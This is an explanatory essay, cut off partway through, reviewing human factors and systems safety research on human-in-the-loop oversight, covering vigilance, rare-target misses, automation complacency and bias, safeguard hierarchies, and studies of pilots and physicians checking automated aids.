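# Human-in-the-loop design: what human factors and systems safety have found, and why their principles are usually advisory rather than enforced

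## What it means to put a person in the loop, and what counts as enforcement

Human-in-the-loop design means arranging an automated system so that a person must approve what it does, or can stop it. That person is called the operator, a term that covers anyone who monitors, approves or takes over from an automated system. Operators include pilots watching an autopilot, drivers supervising a car that steers itself, doctors answering drug-safety alerts, officials signing computed decisions, and programmers approving the commands of an AI coding agent. The two relevant disciplines are human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and systems safety, the study of how accidents arise from a whole system, including its hardware, software, procedures and staff.

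Organisations usually automate a task because a machine does it faster or more accurately than a person, and then very often ask a person to check the machine. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the best-known statement of this contradiction, but psychologists had anticipated the problem thirty years earlier.

### The division of labour between people and machines

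In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), ten American psychologists compared people with the machines of the day. They wrote the report for the Air Navigation Development Board, a US body planning the future of air traffic control. They thought people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast and forceful responses, repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. Engineers came to know these eleven statements as the Fitts list, after the report's editor, and many took them to mean that each task should go to whichever side does it better.

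The original report was more cautious, warning that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might later build. It was openly sceptical of automatic control with a human monitor. Citing Norman Mackworth's experiments on watchkeeping, it said that people grow bored and inattentive during long, inactive tasks and sometimes fall asleep. The fall in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement. The report also said that a controller could not make sound decisions in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it.

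So Fitts and colleagues proposed reversing the usual arrangement and generally having machines monitor people. They wanted equipment that would make it impossible for anyone to break a basic safety rule, such as the rule against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They noted that railways already worked in roughly this way, with people expediting the traffic and relying mainly on automatic machines to prevent collisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that presented the report, expected readers to dispute the claim that people are poor monitors, and thought that experiments could settle it. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has since called the idea that machines should monitor people a cornerstone of modern system design. That seems to overstate its influence, since many systems still have a person monitoring the machine.

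By 1962 Fitts was calling his own work on the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) quotes this remark but defends him. It argues that the list describes fairly well how designers automate, since they give routine work to the machine and leave diagnosis and planning to people. It also points out that the 1951 report foresaw pilots losing manual skill by relying on the autopilot. Critics answer that the list compares person and machine one task at a time and leaves out how the two work together, an objection that legal scholars have since extended to laws on automated decisions. Both sides can be right, because a list may predict which tasks engineers will automate without showing what the remaining job will be like for the person who does it.

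### What automation leaves for the operator

Bainbridge wrote about that remaining job, mainly in plants that run continuous industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually still has to monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong. She argued that automation removes the conditions under which a person could do either.

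Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator changes the level of a process with few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may have become a novice again. A takeover also generally comes when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which takes more skill than normal operation.

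Mental skill decays too. People readily recall what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching cannot replace that. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Operators also need time to understand what a process is doing before they can control it well. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they made predictions and decisions about the plant as well as learning its current readings. An operator who must step in quickly has no time to do this and acts on minimal information. Automation can also hide a developing fault because the controller compensates for it. The trend becomes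 visible only when the fault exceeds what the controller can correct.

Bainbridge argued that monitoring is harder than it looks. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention to a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and should be left to an automatic alarm, which leaves open who will notice when the alarm fails. A fall in detection does not strictly show that the task is impossible, since an operator who misses more faults still catches some, but that operator is a much weaker safeguard than most designs assume.

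Managers traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them log the readings. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A supervisor can check that the log is complete and punish anyone who leaves a gap, but the operator may still not be paying attention to the readings.

Bainbridge finally argues that an operator who must monitor the computer has an impossible task. A computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person, weighing more factors against more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the decision, it is hard to say on what grounds the operator should overrule it.

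The argument is strongest when the decision is fast and fully specified, and weaker when people have more time and information. Bainbridge granted that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and a reviewer with an afternoon and independent evidence to consult is better placed than the plant operator. Putting an operator in that position would mean giving up some of the benefit of automation. She also saw that if people are to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must decide by methods and at a pace that they can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

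Bainbridge wrote a few years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when some managers and regulators wanted to remove operators altogether. In a 2017 tribute that reuses her title, *Ironies of Automation*, Barry Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her by November 2016. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged that the problems she described were still unresolved.

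Researchers have since named several ways that checking fails. Automation complacency is checking a reliable automated system less than its possible failures require. Automation bias is acting on wrong automated advice, or failing to act because the automation gave no warning. Review fatigue is paying less attention to each alert or approval request when there are many and most are harmless. People tend to become complacent when a system is silent for long periods and fatigued when it prompts them constantly, so changing the number of alerts may only replace one problem with the other.

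### The order of precedence

Safety engineers use a ranking of safeguards, called the order of precedence, as a general guide to how far to rely on people. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by engineered protection, warnings, and finally procedures and training. A standard version is in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012).

A mechanical power press illustrates the ranking. The press closes two dies on a piece of metal with enough force to crush a hand. The best option is to remove the hazard, for instance by making the part without closing dies. If that is not feasible, the engineer changes the design to make injury less likely or less severe, perhaps by narrowing the opening until a hand no longer fits. The third option is an engineered device such as a guard with an interlock, a mechanism that prevents an action until a safe condition holds. Here,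 the interlock keeps the press from closing while the guard is open. A warning light ranks below the guard, and a sign telling workers to keep their hands clear, a training course and protective gloves rank last.

Each step down depends more on somebody noticing and doing the right thing. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US research institute for occupational safety, gives this reason for a very similar ranking. Eliminating a hazard, substituting something safer and engineering a barrier all work without much human involvement, whereas work practices and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and supervisors.

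An operator in the loop belongs near the bottom of this order, since the safeguard consists of a display or an alarm plus a procedure for responding to it. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 standard, an engineer cannot record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings, however extensive. For hazards that could kill, cause lasting disability or cost a million dollars or more, relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment "should be avoided". (This is the 2012 wording; GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, lists an amendment of September 2023.) AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a guide for people who work in defence procurement, has a stricter version, in which nobody may rely on written warnings alone for the gravest hazards without a specific waiver. That version requires someone to grant permission, whereas "should be avoided" leaves a project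 free to go ahead without it. The 2012 standard also calls for risk reduction only within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance.

None of this justifies removing people, because an interlock handles only the dangers its designer foresaw. Fitts and colleagues valued human operators for their ability to deal with unforeseen problems. Bainbridge similarly noted that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence. The order of precedence is much less useful for choosing safeguards against unknown hazards than against known ones.

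### Legal force and technical enforcement

An "enforced" safety rule may be one that has legal consequences for whoever breaks it or one that the machine makes impossible to break, and a rule can have both kinds of enforcement or neither. A binding rule is one whose breach has a legal consequence, such as a fine, a recall or a refused licence. An advisory principle is a design rule found in guidance, a voluntary standard or a recommendation, which a company may decline to follow without legal penalty. Technical enforcement is a system feature that makes the unsafe action impossible or stops it, whatever the operator does.

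On power presses, both the law and the machine's design enforce a safety rule. OSHA, the US regulator of workplace safety, requires a two-hand trip, the control that starts the press, to work only when the operator uses both hands at once. If a hand-tripped press has several operating stations, the levers must interlock so that the press moves only when all the operators pull together. An employer who ignores the rule breaks the law, and the press doesn't move if an operator forgets it.

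J. J. Keller's *Safety requirements for mechanical power presses*, a compliance publisher's summary of the US rules, lists other duties, including training operators, supplying hand tools for removing stuck pieces and making sure workers use them. These duties are just as binding, but the press still runs for an untrained worker who reaches in with bare fingers.

Bainbridge's proposals are examples of the remaining two cases. She recommended that a plant shut down automatically where doing so is simple and low-cost. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. This advice was not binding, but a plant that adopts it has a safeguard that acts without waiting for the operator. She also suggested letting operators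 run the process by hand for a short period in each shift to maintain their skills, with simulator practice for any plant where that idea was "laughable". No law required this practice, and no mechanism made it happen. The same is true of the job rotation and rest breaks in NIOSH's guidance.

A safety principle can also be legally binding in one setting and advisory in another. OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control* says employers "should" follow the general ranking of safeguards, while the same agency's press rule makes one consequence of that ranking a legal requirement. MIL-STD-882E becomes mandatory when a solicitation or contract requires it, so it can bind a defence contractor but not a firm that builds similar equipment for civilian buyers.

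Technical enforcement also varies in strength. In ordering software, a hard stop is an alert that blocks an order or command, whereas users can dismiss an ordinary alert and continue. A block that users can switch off protects less than it appears to, and NIOSH lists resistance to such tampering among the features of the most effective engineering controls.

Enforcement also depends on what a mechanism can detect. The two-hand trip works because the safe condition is physical. The press cannot start unless both hands are on the controls, regardless of the operator's state of mind. Software that holds back an action until a person approves it is also an interlock, and a law may require it, but it can detect only that somebody pressed the button. It cannot detect whether that person read the screen, understood it and would have been ready to say no, just as the supervisor reading the log could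 not tell whether the operator had been paying attention.

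## Laboratory experiments on watching reliable machines

Fitts and Bainbridge both relied on Norman Mackworth's experiments when they doubted that people could monitor machines. During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. They had extensive training and obvious reasons to do well, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, describes his experiments as the first systematic effort to study vigilance in the laboratory.

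### The clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with something like a clock face. A pointer moved around it in equal steps, roughly one a second, and at irregular intervals it jumped twice the usual distance. Only about a dozen of these double jumps came in half an hour, and the session lasted two hours. A double jump is easy to see if you are looking at the pointer, so the test mostly measured whether people kept looking and responding. Mackworth reported in 1948 that accuracy dropped about 10 percent after the first half hour and then fell more gradually for the rest of the session.

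Later experiments found that the decline is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into a watch, with at least half of it in the first 15 minutes. In especially demanding tasks, it can start within the first few minutes. Bainbridge's estimate of half an hour of effective attention is therefore a little too high.

How far detection falls depends a lot on the task. People detect more signals when the signals are stronger, last longer (up to about four seconds), and come often or at regular times. They detect fewer when harmless events go by faster, even if the proportion of signals among them stays the same. If the events come at predictable moments, people can rest in between. When Scerbo and colleagues made the timing irregular, so that nobody could safely look away, performance got worse. An operator who must inspect a fast, irregular stream of mostly harmless items, such as a programmer answering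 approval prompts, works under some of the least favourable of these conditions.

Results for complicated displays are much less consistent. Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once and found that detection declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours and found little or no decline, although their subjects still missed many signals. The National Academies review calls the discrepancy perplexing. One possible explanation comes from Fisk and Schneider, who trained people over several hundred trials until detection became nearly effortless, and found that performance then stayed stable through the session. The vigilance decrement is a very common finding, but a designer can't assume that it will appear in every monitoring job, or that people whose performance stays steady are detecting signals well.

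### Rare targets in images that stay on the screen

In the clock test the signal is gone in a second, so a lapse of attention means a miss. Many real checking jobs allow a second look. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a paper on how radiologists search, points out that experts in screening tasks look at images that stay in view until they choose to move on. But targets are rare in these jobs, as they were on the radar patrol. In North America, breast screening finds about three or four cancers for every thousand women.

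Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether rarity alone would cause people to miss targets. Their observers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs on a noisy background. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when one display in a hundred did. When tools were rare, observers also became much quicker to answer that none was there.

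Within a single search, people also miss rare kinds of target more often than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players spotted these 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Some of that gap may arise because players get little practice at recognising items that almost never appear. Operators have the same difficulty with faults that almost never occur.

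### Failing to see and declining to report

A person can miss a target because they couldn't tell it from its surroundings, or because they had some evidence of it and answered "no" anyway. Signal detection theory separates the two using a pair of rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of real targets that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of empty displays on which the observer reports a target. Psychologists convert each rate to a z-score, which is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. A rate of 0.50 has a z-score of 0, a rate of 0.90 has 1.28, and a rate of 0.10 has −1.28. Then:

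- sensitivity, d' = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

An observer with a higher d' is better at telling targets from non-targets. A c of zero means the observer has no bias toward either response, and a positive c means the observer is reluctant to report a target.

An observer with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10 has a d' of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and a c of 0. If the same observer starts to want more evidence before reporting a signal, H might fall to 0.70 and F to 0.02. Then d' is 0.52 + 2.05, or about 2.57, which is practically unchanged, but c rises to about 0.76. Misses triple, from 10 to 30 percent, even though the observer's eyesight and alertness have not declined.

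Real data can closely match this pattern. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had twenty people search arrays of everyday objects for tools. Ten of them could not change their answers. They missed 10 percent of the tools when half the arrays contained one, and 31 percent when only 2 percent did, while false alarms fell from 0.70 to 0.06 percent. With these averages, the formulas give a d' of about 3.7 in both conditions and a criterion that rises from about 0.6 to about 1.4. The estimates for the rarer targets are shaky, because a false-alarm rate of 0.06 percent amounts to about six button presses in the whole group. But results moved the same way in the much larger sample in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, where hits fell from 58 to 40 percent and correct "no" answers rose slightly as targets became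 rarer.

The other ten people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and nearly all their corrections turned a miss into a hit. They missed 4 percent of common tools and 10 percent of rare ones. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many misses in the original experiments were mistaken key presses by observers so used to pressing "no" that they couldn't stop themselves in time. The response times support this, since people answered faster leading up to a miss than leading up to a hit, and slowed down right after a miss although nobody had told them of the error.

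That is good evidence that some misses are slips, but weaker evidence that rarity does no further harm. The correction group had ten people who saw twenty rare targets each, and their miss rate more than doubled, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The effect has also been more persistent in harder searches, including simulated X-rays of luggage. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, explained the effect with two thresholds. One is how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and the other is how long they search before giving up. Both shift when targets are rare. An undo button helps a person who notices the mistake a moment later, but not one who gave up the search before reaching the target.

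The same distinction applies to long watches. As a vigilance experiment goes on, observers give fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. The National Academies review reports that the decline in hits often reflects a more cautious criterion rather than duller perception. Observers often become more cautious because they have learned how rare the signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding conditions, when signals are hard to distinguish, events come quickly, and observers must hold something in memory.

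### Why a sensible observer misses rare targets

A screener can reasonably become more reluctant to report targets when they are rare, up to a point. Suppose a screener with the sensitivity in the worked example (d' = 2.56) looks at 1,000 bags, of which 10 contain a weapon. With a neutral criterion, the screener finds 9 weapons, misses 1 and wrongly stops 99 harmless bags, which makes 100 errors. Under the usual assumptions of the theory, the criterion c that minimizes total errors is the natural logarithm of the odds against a weapon, divided by d'. The odds are 99 to 1, so c should be about 1.8. With that criterion, the screener finds about 3 weapons, misses 7 and wrongly stops 1 harmless bag, which makes 8 errors.

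No airport would want that screener, because a missed weapon does far more harm than an unnecessary search. The neutral criterion is right if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is worse than that, the screener should be even more willing to stop people. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a problem when people respond to how often targets appear and give too little weight to the harm a miss would do. In a laboratory a miss does almost no harm, which is one reason to be cautious about applying the numbers elsewhere.

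Another reason is feedback. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between conditions where targets appeared in 1 to 30 percent of displays and conditions where they appeared in about half. The criterion shifted by 1.80 in units of roughly one standard deviation (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was nearly one unit larger when experimenters told observers after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback almost always confirms that there was nothing there, which presumably teaches people to expect nothing.

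Caruso and colleagues infer that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect for jobs where people rarely learn how they did. In some recent experiments, on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found it at full strength, probably because they told their observers on screen how common targets would be in the next set of trials. People seem to need some basis for believing that targets are rare. Either feedback or plain information can supply it, and an operator who has worked with a reliable machine for years has plenty of both.

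The meta-analysis has weaknesses. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals published striking results more readily, so 1.80 could be too high. Fewer than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough usable data. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2 to 5 percent of trials, far more often than cancers appear in routine screening. However, the statistical model showed no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and earlier experiments had found similar patterns in radiologists and airport security officers.

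The evidence from hospitals is less settled. Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and see fewer than a hundred a day, so hasty button-pressing is unlikely to explain their errors. They also cited a large radiological study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Wolfe disagrees. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, he put the miss rate in breast screening at around 20 or 30 percent and suggested that about half of those misses might be due to the rarity of cancers. This is an informed guess that would be hard to check directly in a clinic.

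Wolfe also thinks that people have little voluntary control over the effect, and that telling yourself the rare thing is important doesn't help much. Fleck and Mitroff's experiment supports this. They warned their observers that tools would be rare, told them to resist falling into automatic "no" answers, and asked them to think of the task as airport security. The group that couldn't correct its answers still missed 31 percent of the tools.

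Some manipulations work better. In several experiments, a short burst of trials with many targets and full feedback made observers more willing to report targets in the following trials, where targets were rare. False feedback, which tells observers that some of their correct "no" answers were misses, has a similar effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) indicates in its title that motivation also helps. The source of people's expectations may matter too. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) builds on earlier findings that expectations formed by experience affect a search differently from those given in instructions.

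All of these methods have drawbacks. A remedy that shifts only the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms, and somebody has to open those suitcases or call back those patients. False feedback also requires an employer to mislead its staff indefinitely, and they probably wouldn't keep believing it.

### Complacency when there is other work to do

Mackworth's and Wolfe's observers had one job, but an operator usually has several, one of which the machine does. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied that situation in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the subjects were supposed to catch.

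The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some people it stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant-reliability groups were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than the others. Parasuraman and colleagues presented this as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance, which until then had been mainly a suspicion about pilots.

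Some people in the constant-automation group had automation that was consistently poor. This suggests that consistency itself, and not only a good average record, can make people monitor less carefully, perhaps because they stop checking once they think they know how a machine behaves. Visible changes in performance give them a reason to keep checking, though nobody would make a real autopilot erratic for that purpose.

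In a further comparison, subjects who only had to monitor the system detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. So they were able to see the failures, and the automation alone did not make them careless. Subjects missed the failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

This result seems to conflict with the clock test, where people with a single job did badly. But the tasks were different, and half an hour is much shorter than Mackworth's two-hour watch. Nearly all experiments of this kind also make the automation fail far more often than a company would tolerate, because experimenters need enough failures to analyse. Somebody who meets several failures in an afternoon has more reason to stay alert than an operator who has met none in ten years. The good performance in the single-task condition therefore doesn't show that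 a dedicated monitor would do well with a very reliable machine.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey drew on the accumulated experiments to propose a general theory that complacency is mainly a problem of attention. It arises when operators have to divide their attention between manual tasks and an automated one. The manual tasks need immediate action, since an aircraft drifts off course if nobody steers it, while the automated task seems to need no help. How far attention shifts depends on the person, the situation and the characteristics of the automation, and these influence one another over time. Parasuraman and Manzey thought the same process occurs when people accept wrong advice from a machine.

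They also found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. More experienced staff and more hours on the equipment are the obvious remedies, and the easiest for an organisation to promise. But if the cause is competition for attention, a skilled operator has the same problem as a beginner. Experience might even make it worse, since a veteran has seen the machine work correctly more often. The conclusion covers only simple practice, so other kinds of training, such as deliberately exposing operators to failures, might still help.

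### Is complacency a fault in the operator?

The experiments compare one group's detection rate with another's. To show that anyone checked too little, an experimenter would also need to know how much checking was right, given the person's other tasks. "Complacency" sounds like a moral failing, so using the word in an accident report seems to imply that the operator should have tried harder, which the experiments don't establish.

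A rough calculation shows why this is difficult. Let p be the chance that a glance at the automated system reveals a failure, L the loss that the glance would then prevent, and k the loss from looking away from other work. The glance is worthwhile if p × L is greater than k. If one glance in a thousand would reveal a failure, L must be more than a thousand times k. For a laboratory subject, missing a malfunction does little harm and poor tracking is visible at once, so ignoring the automation may be reasonable. For a pilot, L can be enormous, but so can the harm from neglecting the aircraft. Even an operator who divides attention in the best possible way can miss a serious failure.

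This objection is stronger against the word than against the findings, because the failures still go unnoticed, whatever the reason. The calculation is also only as accurate as the operator's estimate of p, which comes from experience with the machine. An operator who has never seen it fail will naturally put p close to zero. The manufacturer may have test data suggesting a higher figure, but the operator decides where to look during a shift. Operators can therefore act sensibly given their own estimates and still check less than the system's designers assumed.

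If operators are dividing limited attention among several tasks, telling them to watch the automation more closely means telling them to watch something else less. To improve monitoring, an organisation has to take other work away from them or have an alarm draw their attention to the failure. Discipline and reminders might work if operators were simply lazy, but Parasuraman and Manzey's account also attributes the problem to the combination of tasks.

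Automation shifts attention more in some settings than in others. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report mixed findings on partially automated cars. Some researchers found that drivers looked away from the road markedly more often with the system on, but the results were not consistent. Some found a poor level of mental workload under partial automation, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. A steering system that still needs frequent correction may keep the driver busy enough to stay involved.

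### The trade-off between normal operation and failure

Complacency affects whether an operator notices that the automation has failed. The operator must then do the job without it, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes this harder too. Testing her argument requires a measure of how automated a system is. Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing automation into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a chemical plant, software might only collect temperature readings, or it might also diagnose a fault, recommend closing a valve, and close it. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

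In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see what happens as the degree of automation rises. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also made people worse at recovering when the automation failed and reduced their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the system is doing and will do next. Fitts and colleagues had said much the same about air traffic controllers in 1951, but without experimental evidence.

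The finding presents designers with a tradeoff. Suppose that extra automation saves a plant one unit of loss in every hour of normal running, but adds 500 units to the damage whenever the automation fails. It reduces total loss as long as failures come less than once in 500 hours. Very reliable automation fails far less often than that, so a company can reduce its average loss by installing it, even though the rare failure does more damage. This calculation is less reassuring if a single failure could kill people or destroy the plant, because an average over many hours is little help in deciding whether anyone should accept that risk.

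Researchers dispute how far the trade-off applies outside the laboratory. David Kaber, another human factors researcher, complained that individual experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results and doubted that the scheme was much use to designers. Responding to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that Onnasch and colleagues had used reasonable criteria to pick their 18 studies from a much larger body of research, but they raised a more basic objection. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they hold that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind rather than in degree, and that a complex system's behaviour emerges from interactions among its parts and is essentially unpredictable. If so, results from simple tasks can't be used to deduce how people will perform in a control room. They would rather work inductively, building up knowledge from cases and drawing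 design principles from it.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model against Kaber. He argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. This modest claim doesn't really answer Jamieson and Skraaning, because no refinement of a model based on simple tasks will satisfy anyone who thinks complex systems are different in kind.

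But if results from simple tasks can't show that the trade-off exists in a control room, they can't rule it out either, and designers still have to decide how much to automate. Some findings seem to carry over from novices to professionals, including complacency and the criterion shift for rare targets, but these concern noticing a problem. Recovering from one draws on things that students at a desktop simulation lack, such as years of knowledge of a particular plant, written emergency procedures and colleagues in the same room. It is quite possible that experienced crews notice failures no more reliably than novices but handle them far better afterwards.

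The most useful evidence on this point would come from working crews in realistic simulators, but such experiments are easy to get wrong. The automation has to improve normal performance, or there is no benefit to weigh against poorer recovery from failures. It also has to fail unexpectedly. A crew that knows the study is about automation failures will watch the automation closely, and an experiment in which the automation never fails can't measure recovery. A study with either flaw that finds no trade-off hasn't refuted it. Surprise is also hard to repeat, because a crew that has seen one failure in the simulator will look out for the next.

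## Experiments on following wrong advice and losing skill

In the late 1990s, three American psychologists measured automation bias by comparing people who had an automated aid with people who did the same job without one. Later experiments tested some obvious remedies, and medical researchers have since begun to study doctors who work with AI.

### Missing what the aid misses, and obeying it when it is wrong

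In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Each student kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

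Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Missing an event because the aid missed it is an omission error, and obeying an instruction that the instruments contradict is a commission error. Skitka's *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research, reports that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent, compared with 0.18, or 3 percent, for students without it. Any response counted as noticing the event, even a wrong one. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six.

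The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. The aid was 94 percent reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but their average estimate was about 82 percent, so they expected nearly one instruction in five to be wrong. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 people, but it gives some reason to doubt that a general warning not to trust the machine would help much.

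The aid also helped students on the 88 events where it worked. Those who had it responded correctly about 83 times, compared with 72 for those without it, and over all 100 events they were ahead by 89 to 84. So students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. If an error where the aid fails does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error where it works, the students would have been better off without it. Onnasch and colleagues later found the same kind of trade-off across many experiments.

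Professional pilots make commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they had five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

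### Accountability and a second crew member

If operators relax because they feel the machine is responsible, an employer might try holding them accountable for the result. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots who flew computerised cockpits did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the fact, though, and careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. When describing their decisions, pilots also sometimes "remembered" confirming signs that had not been there, so an operator's sincere statement that they checked is weak evidence that they did.

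According to a thesis by Wilkins at Arizona State University, accountability improved performance in other experiments, including one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000. Airline pilots are already answerable for everything that happens on a flight, so being told by an experimenter that they are accountable may have little effect on them and more on other people.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule an AI system may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, accountability could also give doctors a reason to follow advice they think is wrong.

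Adding a second person, another obvious remedy, did not help students notice unannounced events or resist wrong instructions in an experiment described in Skitka's NASA report. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the same display while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

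If two people independently missed 31 percent of events, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, but the pairs did no better than one person. The report discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. The co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a second person with no other task would help. But both members of each pair relied on the same aid, which alone would make them likely to miss the same events.

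The experimenters also varied the training and the display. Some crews learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must check them, and some also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, but it made no difference. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that trained people can check a wrong instruction when they receive it, but have no cue to look for an event that the aid misses.

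### Physicians with a failing diagnostic aid

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 48 physicians, who should have had more knowledge for judging a machine's advice than students at a desktop simulator. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system that the researchers described as 96 percent accurate. In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations so that the system was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

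Half of the physicians saw the recommendation before they answered. The others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. The second arrangement is a form of cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think for themselves before a machine influences them.

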